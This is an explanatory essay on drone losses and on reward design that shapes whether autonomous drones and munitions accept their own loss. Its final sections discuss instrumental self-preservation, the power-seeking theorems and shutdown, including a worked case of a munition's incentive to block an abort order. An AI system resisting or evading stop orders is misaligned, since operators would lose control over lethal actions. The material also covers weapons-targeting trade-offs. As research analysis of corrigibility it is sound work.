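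The best-documented losses of reusable drones are those of the Reaper. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counted at least 16 shot down over Iran in the first weeks of the war, seven that the Houthis shot down over Yemen in spring 2025, and 12 accidents since 2021. Outlook Business' *Iran May Have Dealt $1Bn Blow To America's Drone Fleet*, citing Bloomberg, put the likely total for the Iran war at between 24 and 30 by May. That total reached 45 in August, about a quarter of the pre-war fleet. TechRadar's *Forty-five Reapers lost as Iran's defenses expose a costly weakness* valued the 45 lost drones at $1.3 billion.

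The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026, updated 5 October) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged, 45 of them Reapers. The Reaper count is often repeated but thinly sourced, since it comes from an August news article that relied on three unnamed officials. The list also combines aircraft that crashed with some that returned to service after light damage.

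Calculating a loss rate from these totals requires knowing how many sorties the Reapers flew. Forty-five losses would be 0.5% of 9,000 sorties but 5% of 900. In the break-even example, the lower rate would favor keeping the $2 million aircraft, and the higher rate would favor replacing it with a cheap one.

Estimates of the Reaper's price are nearly as uncertain. General Atomics confirmed a price of about $16 million to Task & Purpose, which also cites a congressional estimate of $28 million. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026) said a Reaper with a full set of sensors can cost up to $50 million. The sensors probably explain much of the gap, though the manufacturer also benefits from a low figure and an official seeking money for a cheaper successor benefits from a high one.

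General Atomics closed the Reaper production line in 2025, and this matters more than the aircraft's price. With no new Reapers coming, every loss shrinks the fleet, whatever the budget. Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026) reports that the fleet had fallen to about 135 by May, some 54 below the Air Force's minimum. Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026) describes growing concern among Pentagon officials that the campaign was using up drones, cruise missiles and interceptors faster than industry could replace them.

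### The new attritable aircraft

The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* describes the Pentagon's response, a plan to buy vast numbers of disposable drones and fewer expensive, highly capable ones. The second group includes collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face.

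In June 2026, the Air Force awarded the first CCA production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril. It expected to buy more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade but would not disclose the contracts' value, according to *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Military Times, 2026). *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that by September the Air Force wanted at least 500 CCAs by 2032, along with 500 other drones to succeed the Reaper.

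The trade publisher Shephard Media estimates that the first 150 aircraft will cost about $4.5 billion, or $30 million each, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors. The Air Force hopes the price will fall to around $20 million in full production, according to TWZ's *USAF wants MQ-9 Reaper successor at a fraction of the cost* (2026).

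The Reaper's planned successor, the Massed Modular Aircraft, is supposed to cost about half as much as a CCA, or around $10 million. DefenseScoop links the programme directly to the losses over Iran, after which the Air Force wanted large numbers of a cheaper aircraft sooner. According to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026), the notice inviting companies to take part called the current reliance on aircraft that cost more than $30 million "unsustainable" against cheap air defences. Crews could make the new aircraft cheaper for flights into dangerous airspace by leaving off its expensive sensors.

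The table shows what a 1% chance of losing each aircraft costs its owner per sortie.

| Aircraft | Price used | Expected loss per sortie at a 1% loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | $16–50 million | $160,000–500,000 |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | $20–30 million | $200,000–300,000 |
| Massed Modular Aircraft (target price) | About $10 million | About $100,000 |
| Cheap aircraft from the invented example | $200,000 | $2,000 |

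A 1% chance of losing one Reaper is an expected loss equal to the price of five to fourteen LUCAS drones at $35,000 each. LUCAS can't replace the Reaper, because it can't watch a road for twenty hours and report what passes. But the comparison suggests that "attritable" overstates how expendable a $20 million aircraft is. An owner can tolerate such losses for a valuable mission, but not routinely.

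### From a budget to a setting

These calculations apply before take-off, when the owner is choosing which machine to send. In flight the choice is whether to continue or go home, and the fuel used so far is gone in either case. Let *p* be the probability that an attack succeeds, *V* the value of the target, *w* the cost of the weapon, *r* the extra risk of loss from continuing, and *C* the price of the aircraft. Continuing pays if

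*p* × *V* − *w* > *r* × *C*.

The two sides are equal when *V* is (*w* + *r* × *C*) ÷ *p*, which is the aircraft's indifference point in money. Suppose the attack has an 80% chance of success, the weapon costs $50,000 and continuing adds a 2% risk of loss. The indifference point is $112,500 for a $2 million aircraft and $67,500 for a $200,000 one. If the target is worth $90,000, the expensive aircraft should turn back and the cheap one should attack.

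The same formula gives the threat level at which an aircraft should turn back. For a target worth $100,000, continuing is justified at up to 1.5% extra risk of loss for the $2 million aircraft and up to 15% for the $200,000 one. These limits are three times the break-even loss rates in the earlier example, because there the owner could still save $20,000 in fuel and maintenance by not flying. It may therefore make sense to finish a mission that should not have been launched.

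An engineer can put this into software as a few settings. One can limit the chance of loss over the whole mission. If a route crosses three defended areas with risks of 1%, 1% and 2%, the total is just under 4%, and planning software with a limit of 3% would have to find another route. A fuel reserve makes the aircraft turn for home when its remaining fuel equals what the return flight needs plus a margin. A threat threshold makes it turn back if its sensors detect something that raises the estimated risk too far, such as a missile radar that has begun to track it. If the aircraft uses a trained policy, developers may instead train it with a penalty that reflects the cost of losing the aircraft.

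All these settings depend on risk estimates that may be badly wrong. If a new missile makes the true risk three times what the software calculates, an aircraft with a 1.5% limit could face a risk of up to 4.5%. The owner would then lose far more aircraft than intended, even though the software applied its rule correctly.

Some of the inputs can't be taken from accounting records. If a CCA flies ahead of a crewed fighter, the value of continuing the mission includes protecting the pilot's life, and a commander has to decide how much danger to the drone that justifies. Replacing an aircraft may also cost much more than its original price. A commander with 135 Reapers and no production line should protect them more carefully than their price suggests, unless the alternative is to send a crew.

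Commanders used Reapers heavily over Iran to keep aircrews out of danger, Outlook Business reports, although the Reaper is expensive and hard to replace. Acceptable risk there depended more on the mission than on the aircraft's design. The U.S. Air Force now plans to use its future surveillance drones with "greater operational risk tolerance" than traditional aircraft. Someone has to turn that phrase into a number before software can apply it, and a commander may want a different number for a routine patrol than for the rescue of a downed pilot.

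A recoverable munition needs a slightly different formula because attacking always destroys it. If it turns back, it has a probability *s* of getting home, in which case its owner keeps a munition worth *C*. Its indifference point is *s* × *C* ÷ *p*, where *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds. With a price of $80,000, a 90% chance of getting home and an 80% chance of a successful attack, the indifference point is $90,000. It falls as the munition burns fuel and becomes less likely to get home, reaching $50,000 when that chance is 50% and zero when the munition can no longer return.

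On cost alone, a munition low on fuel should attack targets it would have ignored an hour earlier, because the airframe will be lost anyway. But low fuel does not reduce the danger to people near the target, and the formula does not account for whether an attack is lawful. A designer can prevent attacks on these lower-value targets by setting a minimum target value that stays fixed whatever the fuel level, but must accept that some munitions will be lost without hitting anything.

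## How rewards teach a system to survive or accept loss

An engineer can make a rule-based drone turn back sooner by raising its fuel reserve. A trained policy has no such setting, so its developers shape its behaviour through the reward. The price of the airframe affects that behaviour only if they include it in the reward formula. They can also accidentally teach the policy to protect or waste the aircraft, because a destroyed aircraft earns no further rewards and the formula has to assign some value to its loss.

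### Persist or attack

Suppose a loitering munition in a simulator has one target in view. It can dive, which destroys it whether or not it hits, or keep circling. If *p* is the probability of a hit and *R* is the reward for one, diving is worth

*p* × *R*.

The dive leads to a terminal state, after which the munition takes no more actions and receives no more reward. The value of that state is therefore zero.

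Circling earns a smaller reward, *r*, on every step, perhaps because the munition is relaying video. Later rewards count for less. For every step of delay, the training algorithm multiplies them by a discount factor *g*, a number below one. The munition may also not survive to collect them, because the enemy shoots it down with probability *h* on each step. The value of circling, *V*, is this step's reward plus the discounted value of still being there on the next one:

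*V* = *r* + *g*(1 − *h*)*V*, so *V* = *r* ÷ (1 − *g*(1 − *h*)).

If a dive has a 75% chance of a hit and a hit earns a reward of 80, diving is worth 60. Let the reward for each step of circling, *r*, be 1 and the discount factor, *g*, be 0.99. With no danger, circling is worth 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, and training favours a policy that leaves the target alone. If the enemy has a 2% chance of shooting the munition down on each step, circling is worth 1 ÷ 0.0298, or about 34, and training favours the dive. Danger alone can therefore make the same system sacrifice itself, in this case once the risk exceeds about 0.7% per step. The value of circling, *V*, is also the munition's indifference point, the expected reward from a dive at which diving and circling are worth the same.

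This compares diving now with never diving, but the munition could also circle for a while and dive later. That option doesn't change the answer as long as the target stays put and nothing better turns up. At 2% risk, waiting one step and then diving is worth 59.2, which is less than the 60 from diving now. With no risk, it is worth 60.4, so waiting is better.

The prospect of a better target, which a loitering munition usually has, does change the answer. If each step brings a 5% chance of a target worth 200, circling is worth about 137 even at 2% risk, so the munition should pass up the target worth 60.

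Lowering the discount factor *g* has the same effect as raising the danger *h*, because the formula contains them only in the product *g*(1 − *h*). With no danger, lowering *g* from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the value of circling from 100 to 50, which is enough to make the munition dive. Developers often choose *g* to make training stable, and 0.99 is a conventional value.

The effect of the discount factor *g* depends on how long each simulator step lasts. If a step lasts one second, a reward 69 seconds away counts for half. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the same discount factor halves a reward less than seven seconds away. With ten steps a second and a reward of 0.1 for each, the total value of safe circling falls from 100 to 10. A developer who shortens the step without adjusting *g* will train a munition that is much more likely to destroy itself.

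### Penalties for loss and for time

Developers who want the munition to last longer can subtract a penalty, *L*, whenever it is destroyed. Diving is then worth 60 − *L*. Circling also becomes less valuable, because the enemy may shoot the munition down, in which case the penalty arrives one step later:

*V* = (*r* − *g* × *h* × *L*) ÷ (1 − *g*(1 − *h*)).

At 2% risk, circling is worth about 34 − 0.66*L*. Each point of penalty lowers the value of diving by a full point but the value of circling by only two-thirds of a point, because the loss comes later and counts for less. Circling becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 79. At that level both options are worth about −19, and training favours the one with the smaller loss.

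The result depends on which losses developers penalize. They might penalize only losses to enemy fire, reasoning that a dive is the munition's proper use. A penalty of 30 would then cut the value of circling from 34 to 14 and leave the dive at 60. A penalty meant to make the munition careful would thus strengthen its incentive to dive. If they penalized only the dive, a penalty of 27 would be enough to keep the munition circling.

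Developers often subtract a small amount from the reward at each step to discourage delay, but this penalty can teach a system to crash for no purpose. Suppose *r* is −0.1 and there is no danger and no target to find. Circling forever is worth −10 and flying into the ground is worth zero, so training favours the crash. A crash penalty above 10 removes the incentive, as does a landing site within reach with a large enough reward for landing there.

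The landing drone in the first section lost 1 point per second and 100 points for a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, hovering forever also loses a discounted total of 100 points. Before the drone learned to land, its rewards would therefore not favour hovering over an immediate crash.

### The value of being destroyed

Shifting every reward by the same amount can change whether an agent avoids or seeks destruction, because destruction ends the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra point per step adds 100 to the value of continuing forever and nothing to the value of being destroyed now.

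The two theorems by Martin and colleagues depend on this difference. Their idealised agent assigns probabilities to its possible next observations, and these may add up to less than one. If they add up to 0.98, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.02 as the chance of death. It adds nothing to the expected reward, so death counts as zero.

Death has a value of zero in both theorems. The agent avoids certain death in Theorem 7, which requires bounded rewards that are never negative and at least one available action with a nonzero value. That value must be positive, so the action is better than death. In Theorem 8, all rewards are negative, so every way of staying alive is worth less than zero and the agent seeks death.

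An agent can go from meeting the conditions of the first theorem to meeting those of the second without any change in its task. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.5 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward shifts the scale to −1 to 0 and the agent's reward to −0.5. At a discount factor of 0.99, this changes the value of staying alive from 50 to −50, while the value of death remains zero.

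The remedy is to add an explicit death state to the agent's model. The agent enters this state when it dies, never leaves it, and receives a fixed reward there on every step. Martin and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that the agent behaves exactly as before if that reward is zero. But a designer who shifts the other rewards can now shift this one too.

| | Staying alive | Death, no explicit state | Death, explicit state |
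|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| After subtracting 1 from each | −50 | 0 | −100 |

With the explicit state, staying alive is better by 50 in both rows, and the shift has no effect on the choice.

These theorems cover only actions that bring certain and immediate death, so they don't show how an agent treats a 2% risk, which is what a combat aircraft usually faces. They also don't rule out a rewarded suicide attack. In the theorems, an agent that dies on a step gets no reward for that step, whereas a simulator normally gives the last reward together with the terminal state. A simulated munition can therefore receive a reward of 60 for the dive that destroys it, even if none of its rewards is negative.

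Martin and colleagues also consider an agent that has to learn how dangerous its world is. Suppose it starts out thinking that a safe world and one with a 2% chance of death per step are equally likely. An agent in the dangerous world has a 13% chance of surviving 100 steps. If it does, the probability it assigns to being in the dangerous world falls from 50% to about 12%. The more risk it survives, the safer it thinks its world is, because only death would correct the mistake, and death also ends its learning. It may still believe that actions it has never tried are deadly.

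An air force that estimated danger only from the recordings of aircraft that came home would underestimate it, because those recordings leave out the aircraft that were lost. A policy trained in simulation avoids this error, since the algorithm restarts after each loss and learns from it.

### Survival and termination bias

In imitation learning, an algorithm derives the reward from recordings of an expert, such as a pilot, so developers don't write it themselves. One popular method uses a second program, the discriminator, to estimate the probability *D* that an action came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner gets a higher reward for actions with a higher *D*. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − *D*), which is always positive, and log *D*, which is always negative.

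Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that these methods implicitly assign zero reward to whatever follows the end of an attempt. The positive formula therefore encourages the learner to keep going, however the expert behaved, and the negative one encourages it to stop early. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

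Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate survival bias with three positions. The expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal, where the attempt ends. A learner could instead return from the second position to the first and repeat the opening move before finishing. In their example, the opening move earns a reward of about 0.3, the final move about 0.48 and the step back roughly zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 in total and the detour about 1.06, so a learner that is meant to copy the expert gets more reward for delaying the finish.

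In a similar derivation, Jena and colleagues assume a perfect discriminator that rewards only the expert's actions. A learner can copy the expert until just before the end and then alternate between right and wrong moves. This yields more reward than finishing the task whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and developers almost always set it higher.

A drone trained on recordings of dives could acquire either bias. With positive rewards, it might follow the recorded approach and then circle near the target without attacking. With negative rewards, it might crash on the way, since a crash also ends the attempt.

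Either bias can also make a bad method look good. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that differ only in whether every step earns +1 or −1. In both, the learner can keep moving between two positions until time runs out, or move to a third that ends the attempt. An algorithm biased toward early endings does well on the negative task and badly on the positive one, so a developer who ran only the negative task would conclude that the algorithm had learned it.

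Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem in a similar way to the explicit death state. They mark the state that follows the end of an attempt and let the algorithm learn its reward from the recordings instead of automatically setting it to zero. Jena and colleagues object that this treats all endings alike. If the expert's attempts end in success, the algorithm may learn to reward any ending, including failure. An aircraft trained on successful landings, for example, might also be rewarded for crashing, since both end the flight. In Jena and colleagues' small grid worlds, where touching lava or opening the wrong door also ended the attempt, the method settled on inferior policies.

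Jena and colleagues prefer a formula that can be positive or negative, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), and prove that with a perfect discriminator neither looping nor quitting beats the expert's route. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised this formula because the discriminator easily recognises a clumsy learner early in training, so most rewards are negative and the learner tends to end its attempts quickly. The proof is compatible with this criticism, because it identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will reach it. The experiments in favour of the formula use simple grids and three random seeds, so they are weak evidence that it would be reliable in an aircraft.

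### Rewarding survival for its own sake

Survival can also be the whole purpose of a reward. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, sought a reward that would make an agent maximise its chance of surviving a long series of steps. That chance is the product of the survival probabilities at each step, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Yoshida therefore rewards each step with the logarithm of its survival probability. The reward is −0.02 for a step with a 98% chance of survival, −0.69 for one with a 50% chance, and zero only if survival is certain.

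In the test, an agent with a battery moved around a nine-square grid that held food and poison, and it started with no information about which was which. Agents that acted at random typically died within 25 steps. The trained agent lived much longer, kept its battery near the best level, and learned to avoid the poison.

None of these rewards is positive, which can favor an early death, as in Theorem 8. Here it probably didn't, because the penalty for staying safe was so small. Keeping the battery within five points of the best level brings a penalty of at most 0.025 per step. At Yoshida's discount factor of 0.95, those penalties total at most 0.5 over an unlimited future, while a single bite of poison brings an immediate penalty of 0.69.

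The logarithm also makes the agent more cautious than its goal requires. A policy that always gives a 50% chance of surviving the whole series scores −0.69. A policy that gives certain survival in half of attempts and a 1% chance of survival in the rest survives slightly more often, 50.5% of the time, but scores −2.3 because the logarithm heavily penalizes near-certain death. The reward also includes no task, so an aircraft trained on it alone would do best to stay on the ground.

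### What air-combat studies reward

Researchers who train simulated combat aircraft have to train them both to survive and to carry out a mission. The four studies compared here all used simulations with simplified opponents and mostly simplified flight. They are evidence of what their developers chose to value and how the trained aircraft behaved as a result, but not of how any weapon in service behaves.

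Lee and Kim (2019), in *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution*, trained a drone to reach a target through overlapping missile defences. Nearly every step gives no reward. The reward depends on the outcome of encounters with missiles and on arrival, with a small deduction for flying at top speed. Because a learner rarely finds such rewards by chance, Lee and Kim added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places and a penalty for lingering in familiar ones. They meant these only to improve the search, but while the bonus lasts, it also raises the value of survival, because the drone must be in the air to collect it. The penalty lowers that value.

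Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*, gave two simulated aircraft a penalty for every step of their duel. An aircraft also loses points if it exceeds its own limits or if its opponent gets into a firing position. This second penalty has to be large. Otherwise an aircraft could avoid the per-step penalties of a long fight by breaking its own limits at the start, like the munition that crashes to stop losing a tenth of a point per step. An aircraft wins by reaching a position from which it can easily attack and its opponent can't easily strike back, so it is never rewarded for accepting its own loss in exchange for a kill.

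Zhu and colleagues begin training a policy with extra hints about good positions and gradually remove them, because a policy trained on hints may learn to follow them at the expense of winning the fight. Their policy won more than 98% of its attacks on an aircraft in level flight. Against policies trained with the hints throughout, or without any, it won an average of 67% of the time.

In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, Fu and Yang (2026) set out to balance survival against the mission explicitly. Their unarmed reconnaissance drone has to get past five hostile drones. They train three policies. One ignores threats and heads for the destination, one weighs progress against detection, and one puts heavy weight on escaping. At each moment, the software follows the policy whose best action scores furthest above that policy's average.

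The balance between mission and survival therefore depends partly on the scale of the penalties. A policy trained with larger penalties will tend to calculate larger differences between actions, and so take control more often. In 50 test runs, the full system succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 64% for a standard single policy, and enemies detected it much less often. The sample is small, and the study gives its exposure figures as a count in one place and as seconds in another.

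*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) is the study that bears most directly on one-way attack. Its simulated aircraft carries one missile and has to chase an opponent, lock on and fire. The aircraft receives a large reward if the missile hits and no success reward if it brings the opponent down by ramming, but training still produced both kinds of kill.

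The rest of the reward probably explains this. It doesn't penalize the aircraft for its own loss, but it does penalize it on every step for being far from the opponent or pointing away from it. Flying straight at the opponent is the quickest way to reduce the distance, and bringing the opponent down ends both the attempt and the penalties. Even for the best policy, whose missile always hit an opponent in straight flight, the penalties canceled about nine-tenths of the success reward. For a policy that hadn't yet learned to fire, ramming would have been a good way to limit them.

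Li and colleagues treat the missile kill as the correct decision, and they made it more valuable than ramming by withholding the success reward for ramming. But they set no penalty for losing the aircraft, so ramming only forfeited that reward. Their simulated opponents also never shoot back, so the study can't show how the policy would trade the aircraft's survival against a kill under fire.

| Study | What raises the reward | What lowers it | Charge for the aircraft's own loss |
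|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Arriving at the target | Flying at top speed | Through the outcome of missile encounters |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reaching a safe firing position | Every step of the fight | Yes, including self-inflicted loss |
| Fu and Yang | Getting closer to the destination and arriving | Detection, leaving the area | Yes, after too long under attack |
| Li and colleagues | A missile hit | Distance, poor aim, extreme altitude, firing | None |

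### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

The best-known demonstration of learned air combat is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which held its final in August 2020. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another using only guns. The winning program, from a small American company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

Heron's program often flew straight at its opponent and fired just before the two aircraft passed. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to practise such attacks because of the danger of collision. In a simulator, the only penalty for a collision is whatever the scoring and the reward assign. The program also received its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor provides. The result was strong evidence that a trained policy could aim and manoeuvre better than a person under the simulation's rules, but weak evidence about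 how it would fly a real aircraft that was meant to return.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Learned policies first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within about 600 metres of it. DARPA has not said who won. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, partly to keep the aircraft within safety rules. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while software flew it.

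Because the X-62A carried people, nobody could accept losing it in exchange for a simulated kill. Later programmes have begun to remove that constraint. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, deals with several aircraft fighting at long range. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of Helsing's software in mock long-range combat, though a pilot was still in the cockpit.

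The collaborative combat aircraft that entered production in June 2026 have no cockpit. Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, is one of two companies the Air Force chose to supply mission software for the first of these aircraft. Public descriptions of that software don't reveal how it weighs the loss of the aircraft, or how much of this a learned policy decides, so we can't assume that it inherited Heron's head-on attacks of 2020.

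### Team rewards and sacrifice

These aircraft are meant to fly in groups, where one machine's loss can save another. None of the four studies above trains a team, so this section uses a worked example instead. Suppose a missile heading for an aircraft has a 90% chance of destroying it, and the aircraft's future is worth 100. A nearby drone, whose future is worth 34, can block the missile but would be lost.

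If the drone's reward counts only its own future, blocking is worth zero and staying clear is worth 34, so training teaches it to stay clear. If the reward is the total for both aircraft, blocking is worth 100 and staying clear is worth 44 (34 for the drone plus 10 for a 10% chance of keeping the other aircraft), so training favours the sacrifice.

In general, blocking is the better choice if the reduction in the other aircraft's risk, multiplied by that aircraft's value, exceeds the value of the drone's own future. That future is worth less when the drone is in danger. In safe surroundings it would be worth 100, as in the first example, and giving it up for an expected gain of 90 would be a mistake.

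Getting an algorithm to learn this is harder than writing it down. The drone's record of the attempt normally ends when the drone is destroyed, before the 100 that its sacrifice saved arrives, so blocking looks worthless. Researchers call this the posthumous credit assignment problem. One solution is to keep crediting the drone with the team's rewards after its loss, which in effect gives it an explicit death state whose value depends on how well the survivors do.

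The team total is also a noisy measure of what any one drone did. In the example, blocking improves the total by 56. If nine other drones are also flying, and each one's result varies independently by about 30 between attempts, their combined result varies by about 90, which easily hides that gain. With 99 other drones it varies by about 300, and the algorithm needs about eleven times as many attempts to detect the same gain. Sacrifices are also rare early in training, because a policy that acts almost at random seldom flies a drone into a missile's path at the right moment.

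Developers can reduce the noise by rewarding each drone for the difference it made. From the team's actual total, they subtract the total it would have achieved if that drone had done something ordinary, such as holding its course. The other drones' luck then largely cancels out, and the blocking drone receives its 56. Developers can work out the alternative total by rerunning the attempt in a simulator, but after a real flight they can only estimate it.

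The problem is harder when two drones could both block the missile. The team keeps 134 if one blocks and the other stays clear, 100 if both block, and an expected 78 if neither does. Two copies of the same policy that see the same situation and can't communicate can't decide which should go. Their best option is for each to block at random about 62% of the time, which yields about 113 on average. A link between them, or a fixed order of precedence, would recover the remaining 21.

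A team reward can also make drones too ready to sacrifice themselves. If developers value a crewed aircraft at 1,000, a drone worth 34 should block a missile whenever doing so cuts the crew's risk by more than 3.4 percentage points. Software that overestimates the threat by five points would sacrifice drones to block missiles that were going to miss. If the aircraft were valued at 100, the threshold would be 34 points, and the same error would rarely matter. The more the protected aircraft is worth, the more accurately the drone has to judge whether the aircraft is in danger.

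## Survival as a means to a goal, and the problem of stopping the system

A system that plans can protect itself even if survival is not written into its reward or code. Suppose a drone has orders to photograph a bridge at noon and again at six. It must still be flying at six, so software that searches for the best plan will steer it around a missile site. An operator's order to stop would also prevent the second photograph, so the same search could in principle favour plans that avoid the order.

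### The instrumental argument

Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is toward self-protection. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a version of the argument that is easier to check. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can often make success more likely by still being around to act, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers placed no value on survival itself. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he points out that nobody would say people have a drive to file a tax return, even though most have good reasons to do it.

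The argument has three premises. First, the system must plan ahead, which means comparing actions by their predicted results. Second, its predictions must account for its own loss, even if only by predicting that a destroyed drone takes no more photographs. Third, the system must still have to be working for its goal to be achieved.

The bridge drone example shows what each premise contributes. Suppose each photograph is worth 10. The short route between them carries a 30% risk of losing the drone, and a detour avoids that risk but burns extra fuel worth 1. The short route then has an expected value of 7 (70% of 10) and the detour a value of 9 (10 minus 1), so the planner takes the detour. A planner that planned only as far as noon would ignore the danger. A planner whose model left out the missile site would value the routes at 10 and 9 and choose the short one. A planner whose model included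 a second drone ready to take the later photograph would also choose the short route, because losing the first drone would no longer affect the goal.

This last case is common with software. Bostrom observes that programs can copy themselves, so they may have little reason to preserve any particular body. If fifty drones run the same program and any of them can finish the job, no single drone has much reason to survive under this argument.

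A trained policy may avoid danger without planning, because training rewarded it for doing so. Telling the software about the second drone could show whether it is planning. A planner would switch to the short route immediately, while a trained policy might keep taking the detour if its training never included a replacement drone.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that survival or power would help an agent achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, which the argument tends to treat as one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The bridge drone could have competing goals too. If the detour crossed neutral airspace and the drone's designers had set the penalty for crossing it at more than 2,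 the drone would accept the 30% risk. The instrumental argument gives a system a reason to survive, but the strength of that reason depends on everything else the system values.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They take an environment with a finite set of states and actions that lead from one state to another, and examine which actions are best under many different reward functions.

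In a simple example, a system can either shut down or stay on and settle in place A or place B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three end states in six ways. A system that maximises its average reward over unlimited time will end up in the state with reward 3, which is "off" in two of the six assignments and A or B in the other four. Staying on is therefore best in two-thirds of cases, even though none of them rewards survival itself. With 99 places to settle instead of two, staying on is best in 99% of cases.

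Turner and colleagues prove a general result about rearranging the rewards in any reward formula among the states in every possible way. At least as many rearrangements favour ending up somewhere other than a given final state as favour that state, and usually more do. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward formulas therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even those very different from the game's own score.

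The proofs cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the system can observe fully. The main result on shutdown also assumes that the system maximises average reward over unlimited time, so temporary gains do not count. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They also conjecture that such systems would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

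The argument is weakest where it moves from counting reward formulas to predicting what a particular system will do. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to choose good rewards and don't pick them at random. Thorstad adds that an agent pursues its own values, so rearranging the rewards is little help in predicting how it will behave. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave. If shutdown led to 98 such states and staying on led to two, 98% of the orderings in the small example would favour shutdown. It is much more plausible that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour than that engineers could remove the danger by adding harmless states, and this undermines the original count as well.

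Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the theorems to trained systems by assuming that a system is equally likely to have learned any reward formula that fits its training. Thorstad's other paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this assumption treats every new situation as if earlier learning had no bearing on it. If that were so, a drone that had learned to obey abort orders over land would be no more likely to obey than to disobey one over water. Trained systems do make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but they usually carry over more of what they learned than the assumption allows.

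Gallow reached a more modest result in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that agents with randomly selected desires are biased toward choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their existing desires. This bias makes some behaviour more likely, but it does not show that nearly every system will resist being switched off.

### Accepting loss and accepting a stop

A one-way munition needs to survive only until impact to achieve its goal, so by this argument it has a reason to avoid air defences on the way but no reason to outlive the strike.

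An abort is different because it prevents the hit. The dive in the previous section was worth 60. If an abort ends the mission and earns nothing, and the software places no value on obedience, then blocking the abort is worth 60. The munition's survival doesn't enter the calculation. If the munition could return to circling after an abort, which was worth about 34 at a 2% risk per step, the incentive to block the abort would fall to about 26. It would disappear if circling were worth more than the dive.

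The theorems of Turner and colleagues can be adapted to this case. A munition can't stay on forever, since every flight ends in a strike, a crash or a landing. But while it circles over 20 targets, it can still end its flight in any of 20 strikes, whereas if it follows an order to fly to a disposal area, only one ending is left. If rewards were assigned at random, the disposal area would be the best of these 21 endings about 5% of the time. The objection to counting applies here too, because no developer assigns rewards at random.

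Accepting loss and accepting a stop are therefore separate properties, and a system can have either without the other.

| | Obeys an abort or recall | Continues despite the order |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts its own loss** | A munition that dives on its target but breaks off when its operator says so | A munition that completes its dive regardless |
| **Avoids its own loss** | A reusable aircraft that evades fire and returns when recalled | A reusable aircraft that evades fire but stays on its mission after a recall |

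The indifference point measures only whether a system accepts loss. To test whether it obeys an order to stop, a tester could send abort orders in simulation while varying the value of the target. A munition that broke off in all 100 runs at a value of 20 but in only 60 runs at a value of 90 would be weighing the order against the target. A munition with a fixed rule to obey that overrode this calculation would break off every time.

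A low indifference point can even be a warning sign, because raising the reward for a hit makes a munition readier to destroy itself but also increases the reward it gives up by obeying an abort. Developers who raise the reward so that a munition never hesitates to attack could therefore make it harder to call off.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

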